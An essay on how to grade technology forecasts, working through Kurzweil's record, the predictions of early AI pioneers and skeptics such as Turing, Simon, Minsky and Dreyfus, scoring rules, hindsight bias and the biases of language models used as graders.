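A later scoring date can make a forecast look better for the wrong reason. Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most teaching would happen at a distance. The second group of volunteers graded in 2020, when COVID-19 had closed schools, and Armstrong told them to ignore its effects and ask only what was true in 2019. One commenter regretted that so many forecasts about remote learning had missed by one year. Another replied that they would have been wrong in 2020 too, since Kurzweil had described a normal way of life, not an emergency.

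A grace period doesn't help when a forecaster keeps moving the date, so each date counts as a separate claim. In 2001 Kurzweil predicted that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to human life expectancy every year, so that a person's remaining years would stop shrinking. It didn't happen by 2011. Luu found that in 2016 he gave the date as 2029. In June 2026, *Legendary futurist predicts the 'end of ageing'* (Hopewell, 2026) reported that he now expects it within about a decade. Over 25 years, the predicted date has moved about 25 years later. Of these three timeline claims, the first is false and the other two are open.

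### Partial credit and claims nobody can judge

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The editors grade them in public a year later. They never edit the original wording and print a one-line reason for each verdict. Out of 69 graded forecasts, they count 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. The score is 48% if partials count as misses, 57% if they count as half a hit, and 67% if they count as hits.

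The choice between counting partials as misses and giving them half credit matters most when there are many partials. Of the ten forecasts from the 2025 edition, two were hits, five were partials and three were misses, so the year scores 20% under the strict method and 45% with half credit. Adding those ten forecasts lowered the strict score for the whole record from 53% to 48%, but lowered the half-credit score only from 59% to 57%, so a reader who saw only the half-credit scores would hardly notice the bad year.

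The editors define a partial as a forecast that was right in direction but failed a condition, such as one that predicted the right event at the wrong size or the right trend through the wrong company. Yet they also list "the right trend and the wrong protagonist" as one of the things their misses have in common, so the boundary appears to be a matter of judgement. They advise readers to treat partials "with appropriate suspicion". They are stricter about dates. In 2018 they predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this a miss in 2019 and have not changed the score, even though chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022.

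The 531 grades from the first group of volunteers to grade Kurzweil's predictions can illustrate how much the overall result depends on the rule used to summarize the grades. The volunteers graded 146 true, 82 weakly true, 73 weakly false and 172 false, and couldn't classify 58.

| Rule | Kurzweil's score for 2009 |
|---|---|
| Only "true" counts | 27% |
| Only "true" counts, leaving out the unclassifiable | 31% |
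| "True" earns one point and "weakly true" half | 35% |
| "True" and "weakly true" both count | 43% |
| Both count, leaving out the unclassifiable | 48% |

Armstrong and colleagues used the fourth rule, and reported 42% because they added rounded figures. They considered this impressive for specific ten-year forecasts. Someone who wanted to could use the same data to say that Kurzweil was right half the time, or that he was wrong nearly three times in four.

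Leaving out claims that nobody can judge rewards vagueness. A forecaster who makes ten clear predictions and gets five right scores 50%. If three of the wrong ones had been worded too loosely to grade, the same forecaster would score 71%. It is better to publish the share that nobody could judge next to the score, as Armstrong and colleagues did with their 11%. Graders should also separate claims that are too vague to judge from claims that more research could settle. Luu marks the first kind "undefined" and the second "unknown". He called the claim that a $1,000 computer could do a trillion calculations a second undefined, because Kurzweil never said which kind of calculation. He called the one about tiny self-controlled machines unknown, because he hadn't looked it up.

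Luu objects to adding up all the grades from several graders, as Armstrong did, and says that each prediction should be decided separately. For each of the 105 predictions for 2019, he averaged the grades, on a scale from 1 for true to 5 for false, and rounded the result. Only three predictions, about 3%, came out as true. Luu is right that 12% of grades being "true" does not mean that 12% of predictions were true. But averages rarely reach either end of a scale when 34 people vote, since a few dissenters are enough to pull them inwards. Luu's method also rates only 32 of the 105 predictions, about 30%, as clearly false, although half of all the grades were "false".

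His criticism is stronger for 2009. One volunteer, whom Luu identifies as Armstrong, graded all 172 statements and another graded about two thirds, so more than half of the grades came from two people. To check how much this mattered, Armstrong and colleagues computed each volunteer's results separately and averaged them, which changed the percentages by only about one point.

### Kurzweil's record as of December 2026

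Kurzweil's best-known open claim is that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In 2002 he bet on the claim against Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002, *By 2029 no computer*). The $20,000 stake will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet.

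*A wager on the Turing test* (2002) sets out a much harder test than the usual one. Three judges each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece, 24 hours in total. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and it must do at least as well as two of the three people when the judges rank all four by how human they seemed.

As of April 2026, the Long Now Foundation still listed the bet as undecided. Headlines about machines passing the Turing test mostly go back to *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025), in which GPT-4.5, playing a persona, usually passed for the human in five-minute conversations. Judges took GPT-4o, which had no persona, for the human only 21% of the time, slightly less often than ELIZA, a simple chat program from the 1960s, with 23%. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025)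 followed Turing's original instructions more closely, and only one participant misidentified the model. Participants needed more than five minutes, and Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot suspect that short time limits helped machines in earlier studies. However, they tested GPT-4, which was already old by then. Neither study came close to two hours per judge.

Whether Kurzweil's claim came true depends on the test. If the claim is that a machine will pass a short Turing test by 2029, it came true four years early. Under the rules he agreed to for his bet with Mitchell Kapor, it is still undecided. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 85% chance in October 2025 to the question posed by Barnett (2020), *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test in the Kurzweil/Kapor Longbet?* On Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?* traders have put his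 chance at 60%. That market pays out for Kurzweil only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he won, so even if a machine were good enough, he could still lose because nobody organised the 24 hours of interviews.

In a film Kurzweil made about his ideas, an artificial character fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033, and he asks whose vision of the future was then correct. If we score each claim separately, Kapor would be right about the timeline and Kurzweil would be right that a machine could pass. Kurzweil adds that Kapor really thinks Kurzweil is wrong by centuries. But the sentence Kapor signed covers only the period to 2029, so it would be unfair to mark him down for the stronger claim.

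The rest of Kurzweil's record is a mixture too:

| Claim | Kind | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will beat the world chess champion by 1998 (book of 1990) | Timeline | True, in May 1997 |
| Early in the next century, portable computers will connect wirelessly to international networks of information (same book) | Timeline | True |
| 172 statements about 2009 (book of 1999) | Mostly timeline | 27% of grades true, 32% false |
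| 105 statements about 2019 (same book) | Mostly timeline | 12% of grades true, 50% false |
| Life expectancy will rise by more than a year per year by 2011 (essay of 2001) | Timeline | False |
| Exponential growth in computing will bring these changes about | Mechanism | Disputed |
| A computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 | Timeline | Open under the rules of the bet |
| Human and machine intelligence will merge by 2045 | Timeline | Open |

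Rennie thinks Kurzweil gets too much credit for foreseeing the online world. By 1987 the French were already using almost three million home terminals to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Kurzweil's prediction came true, but it was less original than his admirers suppose.

His worst forecasts for 2019 were mostly about virtual reality. All 34 volunteers agreed on only five of the 105 statements, and they judged all five "false". Four were about touch, sex or being present through virtual reality, and the fifth was about three-dimensional phone calls. All five would still have been false a couple of years later. The statement with the best average grade was that a human underclass would remain an issue.

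Armstrong and colleagues rejected the mechanism Kurzweil proposed, his "law of accelerating returns", as an account of evolution and history, where he had no expertise. They found it plausible for computing, and they took his results for 2009 as a reason to trust his trend lines more than his personal judgement. Luu thinks even the trend lines were bad. Kurzweil expected computers to improve faster than exponentially, at a time when undergraduate courses were already teaching that older ways of speeding up chips were running out. Both criticisms can be right, because steady exponential growth was enough for several of his forecasts to come true, but the faster growth in his graphs did not happen.

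In September 2026, the Hungarian news site itmania.hu reported that he was standing by his old date of about 2029 (*2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*).

### Who grades, and what they already know

Kurzweil's two counts show why people distrust self-grading. The State of AI Report also grades its own predictions, but it lists more misses than partly correct predictions and gives reasons that an outsider can check. The important question is whether the forecaster publishes enough for someone else to overturn the grade. Kurzweil eventually did, in well over a hundred pages of explanations that let critics see how he counted.

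Outside graders have leanings too. *The New Atlantis*, a magazine unfriendly to Kurzweil's ideas, welcomed a review in which Alex Knapp of *Forbes* found most of the 2009 predictions wrong. The volunteers came from the online forum LessWrong and a discussion board about the future. One reader of their results suggested that they might have marked Kurzweil lower than he marked himself because they didn't know how widespread a new technology already was, or because he overestimated it. The reader proposed showing the volunteers Kurzweil's argument for each grade and counting how many changed their minds, which would separate factual mistakes from differences in how people interpreted the predictions.

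Anyone grading old predictions knows what happened, which makes them prone to hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias in a 1975 experiment. He had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and judge how likely each of four outcomes had been. People he told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it more likely than people he told nothing, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know.

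Hindsight bias can make a vague prediction look as if it must have referred to the event that followed, and it can make a good prediction look trivial. Kurzweil predicted that China would have emerged as a powerful economic player by 2009. One commenter on the results called this obvious. Another replied that it only seems obvious now, since people had once been just as sure about Japan, whose economy then stagnated for years. Armstrong had told graders not to mark any prediction down for being trivial, because they couldn't reliably tell what had been trivial in 1999.

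Scoring each statement separately can give a forecaster credit for predicting no change. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, and added that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true.

Blind grading, which hides the forecaster's name, guards against the halo effect. Kurzweil's graders weren't blind, because the instructions named him, but the nine volunteers worked separately and in random order. Armstrong also gave the statements to users of Youtopia, a site for volunteers, who could choose what to grade and see one another's answers. The Youtopia users marked 41% of the statements false and 16% weakly false, compared with 32% and 14% for the nine volunteers. The Youtopia instructions also left out the reminder to judge only the exact statement, so we can't tell which difference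 lowered the score.

Whoever checks a claim has to learn the outcome, but a second person can first read the original sentence with the name removed and write down what would count as true. The checker then looks up the facts and applies that test. It also helps to give some graders the original claim and others its reverse, such as "by 2009 most portable computers will still have keyboards". If the shares of graders who agree with the two versions add up to more than 100%, the graders are agreeing too easily.

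### Language models as graders

A person needs days to grade 172 statements, and only nine of the 18 people who first volunteered to grade for Armstrong finished any. Language models can do this work much faster. In December 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, took the 930 discussions that had reached the front page of Hacker News, a forum for programmers, in December 2015. He gave each one to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and asked it to describe what happened afterwards, pick out the most prescient and most mistaken comments, and give commenters letter grades. He then ranked the commenters by their average grade. The run took about an hour and cost about $58. Someone has since done similar work on Gary Marcus's claims.

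Karpathy's experiment was a quick demonstration, and it broke several of the rules for grading people fairly. The model already knew how things had turned out when it picked the notable comments, and it could see the commenters' names. It also gave each comment a single grade, even if the comment was right about difficulty and wrong about timing. A more careful scorer could fix all of this with little extra work by extracting the claims first, removing the names and running the grading several times.

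Two studies bear on how far to trust grades given by a model. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Lianmin Zheng and colleagues had models choose the better of two chatbot answers. GPT-4 agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. But some model judges consistently preferred whichever answer came first, and some preferred longer answers even when the extra length only repeated earlier points. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models tended to prefer text they had written themselves, and that this preference was stronger in models that were better at recognising their own text.

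Both studies used models that are now long out of date, and comparing two answers differs from checking whether a forecast came true, but the same faults could still matter here. A model biased toward long answers may score a forecaster who writes long defences, as Kurzweil does, too generously. A scorer might also be wary of letting one company's model grade claims about that company, and could use models from two companies and look at where they disagree.

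When a forecaster is famous, a model may repeat accuracy claims it learned from the web. Luu complains that people online still cite the 86% accuracy Kurzweil gave himself as established fact, so a model asked how accurate he has been may return that number. Asking about each statement separately, with dated evidence and no name, makes this less likely. A person should still check a random sample of the verdicts by hand.

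## Early enthusiasts: Turing, Simon, Newell and Minsky

The founders of AI each made only a handful of predictions with dates, compared with Kurzweil's hundreds, but people still quote these predictions to show that the field has always promised too much. Alan Turing made his in 1950, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell made theirs in a 1957 talk, and Marvin Minsky made his in the 1960s.

Some of these forecasts looked ten years ahead and others fifty, so it helps to divide the time an event took by the time the forecaster allowed. A forecaster who allows ten years for something that takes forty is off by a factor of four.

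| Claim | Kind | Due | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing: computers will store about 10^9 bits | Timeline | About 2000 | True |
| Turing: interrogators will fail at least 30% of the time after five minutes | Timeline | About 2000 | False; came true in 2014 or 2025 (factor 1.3 or 1.5) |
| Turing: people will speak of machines thinking without expecting an argument | Timeline | 2000 | False; disputed today |
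| Dartmouth organisers: a machine can in principle simulate every feature of intelligence | Possibility | None | Open |
| Dartmouth organisers: one summer will bring a significant advance | Timeline | 1956 | False on most readings |
| Simon and Newell: a computer will be world chess champion | Timeline | November 1967 | False; 1997 (factor 4) |
| Simon and Newell: a computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Timeline | November 1967 | False; factor 2 to 7 |
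| Simon and Newell: critics will accept a computer's music | Timeline | November 1967 | Disputed, probably false |
| Simon and Newell: most psychological theories will be programs, or statements about programs | Timeline | November 1967 | False |
| Simon and Newell: computers will get there with human-like rules of thumb | Mechanism | None | False for chess |
| Simon: machines will be capable of any work a man can do | Timeline | 1980 | False; still not true (factor above 3) |
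| Minsky: few parts of intellect will remain beyond machines | Timeline | 1990s | False; arguable today (factor about 2 or more) |

### Turing's fifty years

In one sentence, Turing forecast both the storage capacity of computers and how well they would play the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test. He wrote that in about fifty years, people would be able to program computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 bits to play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

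The storage Turing predicted, a billion bits or 125 megabytes, arrived first. The Cray-2, a 1985 supercomputer, had more than ten times that much memory, and by 2000 a good home computer had about 125 megabytes. Turing remarked in the same paper that until recently a capacity of even a thousand digits had been very rare, so he expected roughly a millionfold increase.

It is harder to say when the second forecast came true, because the result depends on how people run the test. In June 2014 in London, a chatbot called Eugene Goostman deceived a third of its judges in five-minute conversations. Its programmers presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its mistakes. If that test seems too easy, Jones and Bergen's 2025 result for GPT-4.5 is an alternative. Turing's fifty-year forecast therefore came true either 14 or 25 years late. His threshold was also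 low, since even ELIZA came fairly close to it in the 2025 study, with 23%.

Later in his paper, Turing added that he would be surprised if playing the game well needed more than 10^9 bits. This difficulty claim looks wrong so far. Meta's model Llama 3.1, which passed for the human in more than half of its 2025 tests, has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up about 6,500 times Turing's figure, though nobody has shown that a model needs to be that large.

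Turing's third forecast was that by the end of the century one would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". This is a claim about how people talk, so an opinion poll would be the right test, although Turing had called it absurd to use one to settle whether machines can think. The forecast was false in 2000, when philosophers and the public were still divided over that question. In 2020, *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived*, a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, still held that "machine learning" was a better name for most of what people called AI. Companies now sell models with a "thinking" mode and few customers object to the word, but anyone who uses it in an argument about AI should still expect to be contradicted.

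Turing also argued that skeptics doubted machines because they had seen only ones with narrow uses and concluded that all machines must be like that. He thought small storage caused many of these limits, and that complaining about a machine's lack of varied behaviour was just complaining about its storage. But the storage came on time and the varied behaviour didn't, so something else was missing. Gigerenzer and Goldstein point out in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer* that Turing considered teaching machines with the techniques people use to teach children. This idea has lasted better, since today's leading models do learn most of what they can do, although from enormous collections of text.

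Turing was also careful about how much confidence he expressed. He called his forecasts beliefs and wrote that conjectures do no harm as long as the writer clearly distinguishes them from proved facts.

### The Dartmouth summer

Minsky organised the 1956 Dartmouth workshop with the mathematician John McCarthy; Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory; and Nathaniel Rochester, who had designed IBM's first mass-produced general-purpose computer. They asked for two months and ten people to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only humans could then solve, and improve themselves.

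Armstrong and colleagues argue that a sensible reader in 1955 would have trusted this plan more than any other estimate available. Its organisers had used or built computers, so they had direct feedback on what computers could do. They divided the problem into parts, and they knew that searching through every possibility was hopeless and that everyday language differs from formal language. They had already turned complicated problems into simple models that worked, which gave them reason to expect to do so again. Computers were also already doing mathematics that people considered highly skilled work.

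There were also warning signs. Philosophers had long pointed out how complicated the mind is, and the early successes might have come from the easiest problems. Rochester's machine, the IBM 701, had 73,728 bits of memory. Five years earlier, Turing had guessed that a machine would need about 13,500 times as much just to hold a convincing conversation, so anyone who compared the two figures could have seen the gap.

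A commenter on *AI prediction case study 1*, an online version of Armstrong and colleagues' analysis, thought the proposal was closer to a project estimate than a forecast, because it specified the scope, staff and schedule. The right comparison would then be with other ambitious research projects, such as Japan's Fifth Generation programme of the 1980s, which also fell short. The commenter added that planners often adjust such estimates to fit the deadline and budget. This seems right, and it makes the "one summer" claim weaker evidence of what the organisers privately believed.

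That claim required the group to make an advance on only "one or more of these problems". The best candidate is the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in logic. Newell and Simon brought it to Dartmouth, but they and the programmer J. C. Shaw had already developed it elsewhere, so it hardly counts as a product of the summer.

The organisers conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence "so precisely" that a machine could simulate it. Models now use language well, yet nobody has written down a precise description of how to do it. The claim that machines can simulate intelligence therefore looks more plausible every year, while the claim that this would come from precise descriptions looks less so.

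A few years later, Shannon came closer to predicting how AI would work. Muehlhauser quotes him suggesting at a 1961 panel that translation and pattern recognition might need a different type of computer, in which components perform functions in groups and no single component has an easily described job. This fairly describes a modern neural network, except that the network runs as software on digital chips. In 1963, Shannon also correctly expected no spectacular results from simulated nerve cells within a decade or two.

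### Simon and Newell's ten years

Simon gave the talk on 14 November 1957, at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America. Simon and Newell (1958) called its content their joint product in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, so both men should get the credit and the blame. The Logic Theorist was one source of their confidence. According to *The Logic Theorist and its children*, it had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in *Principia Mathematica*, a classic work on the foundations of mathematics, and one of its proofs was more elegant than the original. The two men warned that there were still very few successful programs of this kind, then made four predictions for the next ten years.

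The chess prediction took 39 and a half years to come true, about four times as long as Simon and Newell expected. A strict grader might object that Deep Blue beat the champion without ever holding the title, but they had allowed for this by adding "unless the rules bar it from competition".

For the theorem, everything depends on what one accepts as a computer discovering and proving something new and important.

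| Candidate | Date | Factor | Objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-colour theorem: four colours are enough for any flat map | 1976 | 1.9 | People devised the proof, and the computer checked a long list of cases |
| Robbins problem: whether a short set of axioms defines the algebra of true and false | 1996 | 3.9 | Few people outside logic had heard of it |
| Riemann hypothesis: Levent Alpöge's proof, found with Claude | November 2026 | 6.9 | A mathematician guided the search |

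The talk helps to choose between them. Simon and Newell stressed that the Logic Theorist discovered proofs instead of verifying them, which "a simple algorithm" could do. By their own standard, the four-colour theorem doesn't qualify. The Robbins problem does, because a program written by William McCune at Argonne National Laboratory found the whole proof. If that problem is too obscure to be "important", the first theorem to qualify came in 2026. If "discover" means that the computer must also think of the statement, none of the three counts, since people had conjectured all of them. The most natural reading gives a factor of about four, the same as for chess.

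The music prediction is hard to score because Simon didn't say which critics had to admire the work, or how many. He had heard from "a competent judge" that music by the ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, was already "aesthetically interesting", so on a lenient reading the prediction was almost true when he made it. The strict reading requires a body of critics to admire the work, which had not happened by 1967. In 1997 an audience at the University of Oregon, though not a panel of critics, mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for genuine Bach.

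A copying error changes the meaning of the fourth prediction. Simon and Newell said that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements "about the characteristics of ...". Conversable Economist's transcription ends at "qualitative statements". That version was arguably true already, since plenty of psychological theories in 1957 were qualitative statements.

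The full version of Simon's prediction about psychology was false in 1967. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller was sympathetic to the new approach, had still run no simulations of thinking by 1969. Its computer was in use for about 83 hours a week in 1965–66, and 56 of those went to debugging and maintenance. Simon recalled that even in his own department, most younger colleagues did not become believers. The idea of the mind as a computer spread widely after personal computers reached psychology laboratories in the late 1970s, and Simon agreed with Gigerenzer and Goldstein's explanation for the delay. Cognitive psychologists did adopt Simon's vocabulary, but most theories in psychology as a whole never became statements about programs.

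Simon and Newell also said that there were now "machines that think, that learn, and that create". The mathematician Richard Bellman objected that using such words without defining them was irresponsible. In their reply, *Letter to the Editor* (1958), they said they meant exactly what the words mean when applied to people, and summed up his view of their predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist". Bellman was right that the predictions were incorrect about the deadlines for chess, the theorem and psychology, but the other two charges aren't claims about the future.

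### How Deep Blue won

Simon and Newell distinguished algorithms, which follow a systematic procedure to a guaranteed answer, from heuristics, rules of thumb that usually help but may fail. They argued that people solve most real problems by heuristics, and that researchers had begun to understand those heuristics well enough to program them. For chess, their method was to find out how strong players think and teach the computer to do the same.

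Deep Blue's team took a different approach. Joe Hoane, one of the programmers, said that Deep Blue played "through sheer speed of calculation" and that it was not an artificial intelligence project in any way. AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind introduced in 2017, started from the rules and improved by playing millions of games against itself. Gigerenzer and Goldstein conclude that Simon predicted that a computer would win but not how it would do so.

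An account of the 1997 match on the Washington Examiner's site complicates this a little. The year before, Deep Blue had beaten Kasparov in a game by calculating a tactical sequence that no human would have dared to try. In the second game of 1997, the position was closed and offered no clever tactics, but Deep Blue still won, and the account describes it as playing like a human. A player's style is evidently weak evidence of the method that produces it. Simon's defenders could point out that Deep Blue and AlphaZero both search through possible moves and judge which positions are promising, which is a heuristic in the broad sense. But neither program got its strength from imitating how a grandmaster thinks, which was the distinctive part of Simon's claim.

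The same thing had happened much earlier in theorem proving. By 1960 the logician Hao Wang had written a program that used a systematic procedure to prove more than 200 theorems from *Principia Mathematica* in a few minutes of computing. Simon later accepted that other programs could find proofs faster than the Logic Theorist, but said his aim had been to study the mind. That was one of his aims, though in 1957 he had also told an audience of operations researchers that the Logic Theorist's method would let computers solve their hard practical problems.

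One of his examples of such a problem was an executive drafting a sick-leave policy, who is "searching for words, not numbers". A language model can now draft one in seconds. Simon and Newell were right that computers would eventually handle loosely defined problems like this, but wrong about how. The model learned from text, and nobody had to extract the executive's rules of thumb. Gigerenzer and Goldstein still see a place for Simon's approach. They report that a rule using only the most recent data point forecast flu-related doctor visits much better than Google Flu Trends, an algorithm built from 50 million search terms. That supports simple heuristics for forecasting in an unstable world, a narrower claim than Simon's in 1957.

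Many early researchers also made a difficulty claim about chess. Muehlhauser quotes a 1983 book in which Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recall that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that anyone who understood great chess playing would have reached the core of human intellect. Chess turned out to be one of the easier problems to isolate, and solving it helped very little with language or vision.

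### "Any work" and "within a generation"

In a 1960 essay on whether machines would manage corporations, Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do." He reprinted the essay in a 1965 book, so people give the deadline as either 1980 or 1985. The prediction failed on both dates, and 66 years after the essay, no machine can do the full range of a plumber's or a nurse's work.

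The essay's economic predictions did better. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, judged that they "hold up remarkably well", unlike Simon's better-known predictions about AI. Simon thought people had kept their greatest advantage in flexible general problem-solving, in the flexible use of their senses and hands, and in using their legs to take these abilities wherever they were needed. In 2002 all three claims looked sound. Today the first is in serious doubt, while the other two still hold for most jobs. Langlois also predicted that it would keep making economic sense to build machines with narrow talents. That has aged worse than the predictions he praised, because the big AI companies now put most of their effort into general-purpose models.

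Minsky was cautious in 1961, when he wrote that within "our lifetime" machines "may surpass us in general intelligence". The word "may" makes that nearly impossible to fail. By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect" would remain outside the machine's realm. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the deadline fell between 1992 and 1997. At that time computers could barely translate a paragraph or recognise a cat, so the claim was false. (The more extreme line from 1970 is the one he denied, and it doesn't count here.)

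Minsky's 1967 claim is arguably true now, when models prove major theorems, write software and talk fluently about almost any subject. Others would answer that models still fail at things any competent adult manages. If the claim is true, it took about twice as long as he predicted and came from an approach he had doubted. In 1969 he and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about what simple neural networks can't do. The proofs are correct, but Minsky and Papert also judged that extending the idea to networks with several layers would be sterile, and today's leading models are many-layered networks. Scoring claim by claim therefore counts Minsky, one of the best-known enthusiasts, as a skeptic on this question. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes, research funding for neural networks dwindled to almost nothing soon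 after the book appeared.

### The database of 257 predictions

Four famous people can't show how AI forecasters behave in general. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to collect predictions from the online literature, and they found 257 made between 1950 and 2012. Ninety-five of them gave a timeline for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala analysed them in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), and the later paper by Armstrong and colleagues repeats the main results.

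The forecasts varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years when dates after 2100 are left out. Over a third of the forecasters predicted human-level AI 15 to 25 years after they were writing, as I. J. Good did in 1959 when he guessed 20 years. The analysts reported no visible difference between expert and non-expert forecasts.

That last result was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data had no column identifying experts. The analysts had apparently used a column that recorded whether a forecast rested on "expert authority", meaning an expert opinion given without reasons. Its counts match theirs, with 62 entries in that category and 33 outside it. Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison because they sometimes gave reasons and sometimes didn't. In a post with the same title, Sotala (2016)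 accepted the correction and attributed the error to a misunderstanding about how he had coded the data. Grace could find the error only because the analysts had published their spreadsheet.

Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by their work. In his figures, "AGI researchers" are people working directly towards artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities.

| Group | Human-level AI 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
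|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, with the strongest clustering among AGI researchers and futurists, who had the most reason to be excited. Some of these groups contain very few people, so the exact percentages aren't very reliable.

Grace's project, AI Impacts, also cleaned up the data. Its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* leaves out duplicates, survey averages, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years and some entries that weren't about general AI, which reduces the total from 95 predictions to 65. Among predictions made since 2000, the typical AGI researcher expected human-level AI 18 years earlier than the typical researcher in the rest of AI.

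The cleaned data include six predictions from before 1980, and all six are shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each were equally likely to fall above or below the median, the chance of this would be 1 in 64, so the early public forecasters were unusually optimistic. But AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* reports that a larger early survey doesn't show the same optimism, which fits the cautious answers that computer scientists gave in 1972. People who expect something dramatic are more likely to say so publicly. In *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, AI Impacts estimates that such effects make public forecasts less than a decade too early.

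Someone who predicted in 2010 that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away was naming a date between 2025 and 2035, and most of that period is still to come. The cluster of predictions in that range looked damning in 2012 because people had been making them for half a century and the early ones had all been wrong.

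## Early skeptics: Dreyfus, Bar-Hillel and Lighthill

Simon and Newell's ten-year forecasts provoked the most famous attack on early AI. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Hubert Dreyfus through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to evaluate the AI research that Newell and Simon led. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) compared the researchers to alchemists, who distilled quicksilver from what looked like dirt and then spent centuries failing to turn lead into gold.

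Dreyfus drew on the work of an earlier skeptic, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician who had worked on machine translation and gave up on its main goal in 1960. James Lighthill, a British mathematician, reported on AI as a whole to his country's research council in 1973. All three were judging programs that followed rules and procedures written by people, so a scorer has to determine whether each claim covers only such programs or every computer.

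### What Dreyfus thought was hard

Dreyfus argued that people have three abilities that step-by-step programs lack. One is taking things in without attending to them. He quoted a chess player from one of Simon's studies who began, "I notice that one of his pieces is not defended". People consider fewer than 100 positions before a move, so the player can't have found the weak piece by checking every possibility. Dreyfus called this kind of noticing "zeroing in", and contrasted it with "counting out", the move-by-move calculation that computers could do.

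Another ability is telling what is essential from what isn't. Newell, Shaw and Simon's planning method for logic problems used twelve operations, which they sorted into eight essential and four inessential ones before the method could run. Dreyfus pointed out that the sorting was the insightful part, and that people had done it.

The third ability is tolerating ambiguity. "Stand near me" can mean "press up against me" to a child in a crowd, or "stand a mile away" to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. The listener makes the phrase only as precise as the situation requires. Dreyfus thought that recognising faces and other complicated patterns took all three abilities, and that progress in games, problem solving and translation depended on a breakthrough in pattern recognition.

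He then sorted intelligent activities into four areas and predicted how far digital computers would get in each. A digital computer processes separate symbols in separate steps.

| Area | Dreyfus's examples | His forecast for digital computers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple association | Memorising nonsense syllables, word-by-word dictionaries | Programmable | Programs already did this in 1965 |
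| Simple formal | Nim, checkers, reading a typed page | Progress | A program, Chinook, took the checkers title in 1994 |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go, proofs in hard mathematics | Success only to a small extent | Chess in 1997, Go in 2016, and in 2026 Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude |
| Non-formal | Riddles, translation in context, distorted patterns | None | Understandable translation by 2014; language models now handle all three |

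Dreyfus ranked the four areas well. Computers managed the two easy ones first, and the other two took decades longer. His reasons were also good for the fourth area, because ambiguity and context did block the early translation programs. His distinction between checkers and chess was weaker. He thought they were, in practice, different kinds of problem, but machines won the two world titles only three years apart.

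### The stall and the boundary

Dreyfus described a pattern in AI research in which early, dramatic success on simple tasks gave way to diminishing returns and disappointment. His main example was translation. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five government agencies then spent about $16 million without getting a usable translator. He also cited Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved school geometry theorems. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but this prediction failed.

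Dreyfus was describing the past, but he clearly expected the pattern to continue, and for several years it did. In 1966 a report from the US National Academy of Sciences found no "immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". In 1967 Newell and a colleague retired the General Problem Solver, which they had meant to work on many kinds of problems. Dreyfus (1972) added both events to his record in *What Computers Can't Do* and counted two cycles of about five years each. His claim about stalling was therefore true of translation and general problem solving but false of chess, where programs kept improving.

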